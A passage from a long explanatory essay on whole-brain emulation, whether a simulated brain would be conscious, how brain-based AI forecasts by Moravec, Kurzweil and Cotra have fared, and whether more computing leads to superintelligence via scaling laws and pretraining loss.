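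Later models of mouse cortex are larger. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes one with 230,000 neurons that covers the part that handles vision. Its builders used detailed equations for about 50,000 of the neurons and simple ones for the rest, and they had to adjust the strengths of the synapses before the neurons responded realistically to moving patterns. In November 2025 an American and Japanese team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had many compartments, so the model could represent currents in the dendrites, but it left out learning and the chemicals that alter the brain's overall state. The run showed that a supercomputer can simulate a mouse's cortex at this level of detail, but not that the model's wiring was right, because nobody has mapped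 all those synapses.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. According to Schons, they used 14,000 graphics chips and simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which took about ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which cannot show single cells or synapses. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats such human-scale simulations as feasibility tests.

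The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes another approach, a planned model of the human brain that scientists will train on data collected over five years. It also notes doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful. Such a model might predict brain activity well but, like the diary program, produce its answers differently from the brain.

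### Why data is the bottleneck

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics chips could simulate a mouse brain using the simplest model of a neuron, and about 20,000 could simulate a human one. The largest AI data centres have many more. The simulation would still run slowly, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Computers of the 1980s could have simulated 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, yet no one has faithfully simulated a worm's brain, because modellers lack the measurements they need to set the numbers in their equations.

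Mapping is the task that has improved most, and its cost per neuron shows how far it has to go.

| Brain | Neurons | Recent cost per neuron | Total at that cost | Cost per neuron for a $1 billion map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million | Already met |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1,000, for proofreading alone | $70 billion | About $10 |
| Human | 86 billion | $1,000, if like a mouse's | $86 trillion | About $0.01 |

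The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Proofreading now accounts for most of the cost. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is consistent with the 33 person-years that Mineault reports for the first complete fly connectome. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 1,000 people more than a thousand years.

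Software could change this quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that rejects implausible neuron shapes and cuts proofreading about eightyfold. Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, consistent with Schons's forecast of a few hundred million dollars for the first mouse connectome. E11 Bio, a non-profit organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of coloured proteins. The method uses tissue swollen to many times its normal size, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also show which receptors and other molecules a synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly cannot.

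The largest sample of human brain mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain at a similar resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte disks.

Recording neural activity lags further behind. Researchers can now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data for a mouse and nearly a million times as much for a person. It would also require getting light or electrodes to every part of a living brain without damaging it, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes this as unlikely in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone trying to upload a brain would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from the structure and chemistry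 of a dead brain. Researchers hope to learn how to do this in flies and fish, where they can measure both, but Schons calls the approach speculative.

Schons and the Allen Institute expect good emulations of a fly or young zebrafish in three to eight years. For a human brain, Schons suggests the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with a possible delay of 20 to 50 years. That budget assumes that prices keep falling, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. He doubts that AI will speed up this work as much as it has other fields, because the speed of chemical reactions and microscopes limits much of it. A growth curve for computing power gives little information about any of these steps, so at best it can give an earliest date for uploading.

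### What the results mean for Jones's claim

Critics of uploading can fairly cite several of these findings. The fly model failed where a neuron seems to use neuropeptides, and signals in the worm bypass the wiring. Modellers also lack the numbers that Jones said someone would have to measure or derive from the molecules.

Shiu's model contains no proteins, yet it predicted which of a fly's neurons make the fly feed. That should have been impossible if a nervous system could only be usefully described at the level of its molecules. So at least one circuit has a usable higher level of description, even though nobody designed the circuit to have one.

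The result is much less informative about uploading a person. Evolution shaped the feeding circuit, which is nearly the same in every fly. Mineault notes that learning shapes much more of the cortex in mammals. An uploader wants to preserve what makes each person different, but the fly model has no memories and cannot form any.

The failures also suggest which kind of molecular detail matters. To simulate Usnea accurately, a modeller would probably need to know which peptides it releases, which cells have receptors for them, and how quickly the concentrations rise and fall. A program can represent each of these molecular facts with a few variables. Jones asks for much more, a simulation at the scale of single molecules. The evidence so far supports the need to measure molecules in a brain, but it does not show that a computer has to simulate them one by one.

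An experiment on memory could test this. Flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and the rest to avoid another, then scan their brains. Modellers who did not know how each fly was trained would simulate each brain and predict which smell the fly avoids. If they did much better than chance using only the wiring and synapse sizes, Jones would be wrong about that kind of memory. If they succeeded only after adding the measured amounts of certain proteins, he would be right that a connectome is not enough but wrong that the simulation must track individual molecules. His claim would gain support if models kept failing with all those amounts included, then worked once they tracked individual molecules. Failure alone would be weak evidence, because bad data would also make the models fail.

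Success in flies would not show that the same approach works for people, whose memories may involve mechanisms that flies lack. It would still be better evidence than a video of an emulated insect walking. The emulations now planned may not provide this evidence, because Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many animals, which would leave no individual's memories to check.

### Whether a correct simulation would have a mind

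Suppose that someone solves all these problems and an upload behaves exactly as the original person would. It will say it is conscious if asked, because the person would have said so. Its behaviour cannot show whether this is true, since people who think the upload is conscious and people who think it is not expect the same behaviour.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is the state that injuries cause and that leads to wincing, distress and attempts to escape. If they are right, a computer whose states stand in the right causal relations has a mind, whatever it is made of.

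Chalmers gives the best-known argument that consciousness would survive copying, although he does not think function alone can explain it. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person would at some stage be thinking clearly and sincerely reporting vivid experiences while having only dim ones. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness stays the same throughout.

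The philosopher John Searle rejected functionalism in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He also considered a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like that brain's synapses, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

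The usual reply is that the whole system understands, and the man is only one component of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without understanding a word. This is less convincing than it sounds when applied to a brain, because a man who memorised the state of 86 billion neurons would be so unlike any real person that intuitions about him deserve little weight. The storm comparison also assumes what it is meant to prove, that a mind is like a storm, which is not wet when simulated. Functionalists think a mind is more like a calculator, which still adds when simulated.

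The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more detailed case for the biological side in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and in a January 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He argues that a brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive, and that feelings such as hunger and fear arise from the brain's predictions about the body's condition. If consciousness depends on that process, a computer with no life to maintain may not be conscious, however intelligent it is. He also disputes the replacement argument, because some neurons may fire partly to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip that reproduced everything they do would need a metabolism too.

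A defender of Chalmers can answer that the chip only has to send the right signals at the right times, and that a program can calculate when a neuron's metabolism would make it fire. That answer works if signals are all that matters to consciousness. Seth doubts this, and a program that simulates metabolism does not keep anything alive. Each side relies on a premise that the other rejects, though Seth's side still has to explain why metabolism itself should produce experience.

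In a 2025 article, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru took a position between the two, which they call biological computationalism. They agree that brains compute, but think they do so differently from digital computers. In their view, a brain mixes separate pulses with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and its small-scale and large-scale processes shape one another so closely that no program can be separated from the tissue that runs it. Their argument resembles Jones's argument about layers but reaches a different conclusion. Even if scale separation held well enough to predict behaviour, they could still say that consciousness depends on what the prediction left out.

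The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, whatever program they are running, and does not require the system to be alive. On this theory, a perfect brain emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, because the computer's circuits are connected very differently from a brain's. The same emulation might have a great deal of consciousness on a machine whose circuits were physically wired like the brain.

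## How forecasts based on the brain have fared

Many of the dates that Moravec and Kurzweil named have now passed, so their forecasts for those dates can be checked, whereas experiments may never settle whether an upload would be conscious. Each of them made one claim about hardware and another about what AI would be able to do once the hardware existed. These claims need to be scored separately, because fast computers can arrive on time without AI gaining the predicted abilities, and AI can also gain those abilities while the computers it needs are still expensive.

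### Hardware

| Forecast | Predicted date | Actual or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: a supercomputer performs 10^13 operations per second | 2010 | Early 2000s |
| Moravec, 1998: $1,000 buys 10^14 | 2020s | By 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: a supercomputer performs 2 × 10^16 | 2010 | 2012 or 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: $4,000 buys 2 × 10^16 | 2019 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2033 to 2038 |

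The likely dates extend Kurzweil's own price figure for 2023, with speed per dollar doubling every sixteen months or every 2.1 years.

Moravec's forecasts were fairly accurate. His 1988 forecast for supercomputers was too cautious. He recalled in 2004 that several machines had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had just matched that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Yudkowsky dates the milestone to 2008 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which would make the forecast almost exact. Moravec's price forecasts also held up. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, put the cost of a billion FLOP/s at about $3, when Moravec's curve implied about $1. By 2023, $1,000 bought the speed he had expected in the 2020s, at least in the simple arithmetic that AI chips do best.

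Moravec was wrong about memory. He noted that computers had always had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS, the same ratio he estimated for a brain, but NVIDIA's GB300 performs about 17,000 MIPS per megabyte of its fast memory.

Kurzweil's prices were much too optimistic. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared the $4,000 computer he had predicted would match the brain by 2019 with an Apple iMac Pro. The iMac cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,800 times too few. It is a harsh test, because Kurzweil had in mind simple neural-network arithmetic, which other chips do far better. But even by his own figure for 2023, four years after the deadline, $4,000 bought only 8 × 10^14 operations per second, 25 times too few. He had wrongly assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

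He also expected a $1,000 computer to be a thousand times more powerful than a brain by 2030, according to Computerwoche, a German trade magazine. For this to happen, price-performance would have to double every three or four months between now and then, even using his lower estimate for the brain, 10^16.

### Abilities

Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive with the hardware, around 2010, but nothing like it existed then. Less ambitiously, Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, predicted that by 2010 companies might sell "universal robots" as big as people that could do almost any simple chore. They would need only 5,000 MIPS, which he considered equivalent to a lizard's brain. By 2015 his price curve gave 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000, over 400 times as much, and still nobody sold such a robot. Either a lizard's brain does far more than his retina calculation suggested, or the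 robots lacked something other than computing power. He did correctly predict robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge.

In 1998 Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computing slowly floods. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century. Computers have since mastered the skills in the foothills, as he predicted, and AI now proves theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. But he had put social and physical skills at the same height, and language models became fluent in conversation while robots were still clumsy.

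Kurzweil's forecasts of what computers would be able to do have fared better than his forecasts of prices. He wrote in 2001 that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and language models began to do this at about the end of that decade. He also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Language models can already pass for people in short typed conversations, so that date looks much more reasonable now than it did in 1999.

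His plan to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain looks worse. His evidence, quoted by AI Impacts, was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. Engineers built language models by training networks that borrow only loosely from biology on huge amounts of text, and nobody got the design from a brain scan.

A few good dates are also weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy when he has made hundreds of predictions. Kurzweil judged that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside graders put his accuracy below 50%, and one group rated 30% of the predictions true and 57% false. Volunteers who later graded his predictions for 2019 found about half of them plainly false. Still, many of these predictions were specific, so even 30% accuracy may be much better than chance.

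### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer as fast as a brain can't do much until someone has trained it. Moravec and Kurzweil said little about what that training would cost. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made this cost the centre of a long report on when AI would arrive. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

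She estimated the total number of operations needed for training, not the number per second. Nobody knew this total, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists the anchors in a guide to the report.

| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
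| Network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

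The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six figures are too low.

The three network anchors start from the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about that speed and have as many adjustable numbers as a network of that size normally has. She then used measured trends to estimate how many examples such a network needs. The "horizon" is the time it takes to find out whether a change made the model better or worse. It is almost zero for a model that predicts the next word but might be months for one that runs a company, so each example for the second model takes far more computing.

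The other figures involve large adjustments and guesses. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra's lifetime figure is far higher, partly because engineers' early designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another reason was that a very low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being transformative. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each computed as much as a nematode worm.

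Cotra then estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. She expected spending on a single training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded 2052 to 2050.

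### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had already rejected the brain's speed as a yardstick for AI, and he thought the computation needed to train a brain was no better. He also argued that an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high by the time anyone acts on it, because people keep learning how to build AI and rarely lose that knowledge. He had dismissed an earlier estimate based on evolution, about 10^43 operations, for the same reason.

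Cotra's model allowed for better methods by steadily halving the computing required, but Yudkowsky doubted that this could represent how methods improve. On her assumption, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing. He found this hard to believe, because the techniques behind modern networks had barely begun to appear in 2006. If the computing required had instead fallen by a factor of three every year, researchers in 2006 would have needed about 14 million times as much, which is easier to reconcile with what happened.

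He also mentioned the writer Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's rounded date is exactly thirty years after her forecast.

Cotra published a median and a full set of probabilities, and people used them as a forecast. The early arrival of AI would count against 2050 as a forecast, though not as the soft upper bound that Karnofsky describes.

### What the model got wrong

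Scott Alexander revisited the model in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* It relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to compare the model's assumptions with what had happened since 2020. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to the original model.

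| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing (the product of the two) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. They didn't account for companies letting training runs go on for longer, which explains part of the gap in the first row. About three-quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

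Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how quickly the computing needed to reach it falls. Cotra's main source did this for AlexNet, a network that made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. By 2019 a newer design reached the same accuracy with 44 times less computing, which means the amount needed had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because people can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on something so broad. She also wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

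Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only part of the gap. Even a halving every sixteen months is growth of 1.7 times a year, far below 3.0. Alexander says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with few improvements left to find. This finding is also a reason to be cautious about the 3.0 figure, because there may be no single rate for all abilities and model sizes.

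When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound but one bad number ruined the result, and that the odd anchors made little difference. By the weights in Cotra's table, the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, so removing all the other anchors leaves it roughly where it was.

Critics of Alexander reject even this partial defence. They argue that a method which seriously considers the computing done by prehistoric worms no longer addresses the question, and that an absurdly high guess cancelling out an absurdly low one is not reassuring. In their view, rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or three, but not when nobody knows whether an input is relevant at all. They also dispute Alexander's claim that no new paradigm has appeared. Since 2024, AI models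 have improved a great deal by working through problems at length before answering, which Cotra's model did not include. Alexander considers that change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

The critics are right that the corrected date does not show the anchors were sound. Suppose effective computing started at GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and grew at a constant rate, without the limits on prices and spending Cotra included.

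| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

A forecaster who believed in the lifetime anchor and slow progress would predict that AI arrives in 2029, and one who believed in the medium-horizon anchor and fast progress would predict 2031. Their estimates of how much computing AI needs differ by a factor of three million, yet its arrival around 2030 would fit both forecasts. By this calculation, training passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is mild evidence against the lowest figure but hardly tests the others.

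Alexander's judgement that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late is also based on other forecasts, since transformative AI has not yet arrived. In early 2026 those forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022. Her original model gave some chance, but less than 10%, to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for factors such as algorithmic progress.

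### Why the errors ran both ways

Critics expected comparisons with the brain to produce forecasts that were too early. Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early because growth was slower than he assumed, which gives some support to the objection about growth. Moravec's robots also came later than he predicted, and neuroscientists can fairly suspect that his estimate for a lizard was too low. But Cotra's date now looks too late, even though she allowed for prices levelling off and for requirements as high as 10^41 operations. She mainly underestimated how quickly people would find better ways to train AI, which neither objection concerns.

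The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replied that AI seems likely to arrive before the end of Moore's law matters much. If he is right, a critic who correctly predicts how chips will develop could still misjudge when AI will arrive.

A roughly correct date is weak evidence for the method that produced it. Platt's joke requires no knowledge of brains or computers, yet applied in 1999 it gives 2029, the year Kurzweil chose. If a machine passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for holding to an unpopular date for thirty years, but his method will deserve less credit because cheap brain-equivalent hardware and the reverse-engineered brain were supposed to come first.

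Moravec was right about the more general point that the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for human-level intelligence. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought at the time that they were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Later systems needed an enormous amount of computing, which supports Moravec's view even if his exact figure for the brain is wrong.

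Moravec was less successful in judging which price mattered, since he thought that AI would have to wait until a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000. But he also predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would train programs that any number of robots could then copy. Companies now do this on a much larger scale. They can justify the expense because they train a model once and then sell access to millions of people.

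Copying a brain has not benefited in the same way. Kurzweil expected computers to simulate an entire human brain by 2025. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19 calculations per second. The largest AI data centre is more than a hundred times faster than that, but nobody has mapped a human brain for it to simulate.

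## Whether more computing leads to superintelligence

A computer that ran one brain perfectly would add only one mind of human ability. The argument from computing power therefore needs a last step, from machines that match people to machines that far exceed them. People who defend that step usually appeal to AI's ability to improve AI, not to growth in computing power.

### The intelligence explosion

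In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This argument needs a premise that Chalmers later spelled out as his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more capable than its designers could then build one 10% more capable than itself, and so on.

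Each improvement makes AI better at research, but the next improvement may take more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and every doubling lets AI do twice as much research per month.

| Research each new doubling needs | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12, 9, 7, 5 | An explosion: the times add up to 48 months |
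| 2 times the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times the last | 12, 18, 27, 41 | Growth keeps slowing |

This calculation does not use Moore's law. If better software were enough to sustain it, the explosion in the first row could happen without more chips. In the third row, outside growth in computing power could keep progress going, but AI's work on itself would not cause an explosion. The argument therefore depends on the returns to research effort and does not require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

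In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the rate of improvement in AI as the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement takes. In his most dramatic example, recalcitrance falls as AI gets smarter, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

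The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect accelerating growth to continue from there through several orders of magnitude. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

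His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so the fish that remain are the deep and wary ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research behind each doubling grew eighteenfold.

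That last figure only slightly weakens the case for a speed explosion. Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In the speed explosion that Chalmers described, researchers running on the newest computers work twice as fast after every doubling. If each doubling also takes 14% more research, the doublings take a little under five years in total, instead of four. Thorstad is right that a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. But in this argument research effort compounds too, and it would grow much faster than productivity fell if the decline continued at the rate measured for chips.

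The argument that more computing leads to superintelligence holds only if faster thinking means faster research, and here the objection about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building a chip factory takes years however quickly its designers think. AI research doesn't require building a factory, but researchers still have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time.

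Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In a survey he cites, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

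Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of task that leading AI systems could complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much AI contributes to AI research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

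He begins from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. One reply is that growth rates have jumped before. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Two jumps are too few to predict a third, but they make another somewhat less extraordinary.

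Even if Thorstad is entirely right, his argument does not rule out superintelligence. He points out that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. That growth would still produce a superintelligence by 2050. He also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. It is unclear what being a thousand times more intelligent than people would mean, but a system could greatly exceed the best of them in almost every field without reaching that level.

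### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

Researchers can measure diminishing returns directly in language models. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions. For the text "I really like chocolate", researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after "I really like". They do the same for every token in a test set and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

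A scaling law states how the loss falls as training gets bigger. The usual form is a power law,

L = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−a),

where C is the computing used for training and L₀ is the loss at some starting amount C₀. Early measurements on language models put the exponent a at about 0.05. Starting from a loss of 3, that gives the following.

| Computing used | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
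| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.23 |

If the run in the first row cost $100 million, the run in the last row would cost $1 trillion at the same prices. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. Dettmers claims that linear progress needs exponential resources. If anything, this understates the difficulty, because here even exponentially growing resources bring shrinking gains. Real text also contains choices that nobody could predict, so the loss must level off above zero.

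One reply is that the computing in the formula need not come from more chips, because a better training method has the same effect. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate measured since 2020, they add the equivalent of one row of the table about every two years. Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for roughly $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much computing, which beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text.

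But better methods require new ideas, which Thorstad expects to get harder to find. Some methods also work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If many methods are like that, part of what looks like progress in ideas comes from growth in computing, and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how often companies are likely to measure their progress.

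The other reply is that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, does not directly measure its ability. A small improvement in prediction may enable a model to solve a class of problems it could not solve before. Until late 2026, outsiders had little data from the leading companies to check this.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. He believes that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training ever better predictors, and that most other techniques only make use of it. He linked levels of loss to abilities, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The middle column shows each loss as the probability that a model typically assigns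 to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | A steady stream of pioneering results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Possibly another jump |

GPT-4 could not do research mathematics, but a model only seven percentage points better at predicting the next token can. Measured by loss alone, this improvement looks like steeply diminishing returns, though a mathematician would call it a revolution. The last row is a guess. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

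The loss has also fallen faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. From 2022 the loss fell by 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and takes less than one at the later rate. If effective computing grew steadily, a scaling law would predict that the fall in loss would slow down, since each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the last.

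The figure of seven is tentative. It comes from a few models, and the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Broader indexes of AI ability show no matching break in early 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster this year, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

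*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation that fits the dates well. It points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up after that delay. Between GPT-4, in March 2023, and a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, the average fall is about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the recent one. That average may be a better guide to the next few years than either of those rates.

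### Kaplan's doubts about the measure

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve and lists drawbacks of using loss this way. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

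oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, which set loss beside a score on a general index of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
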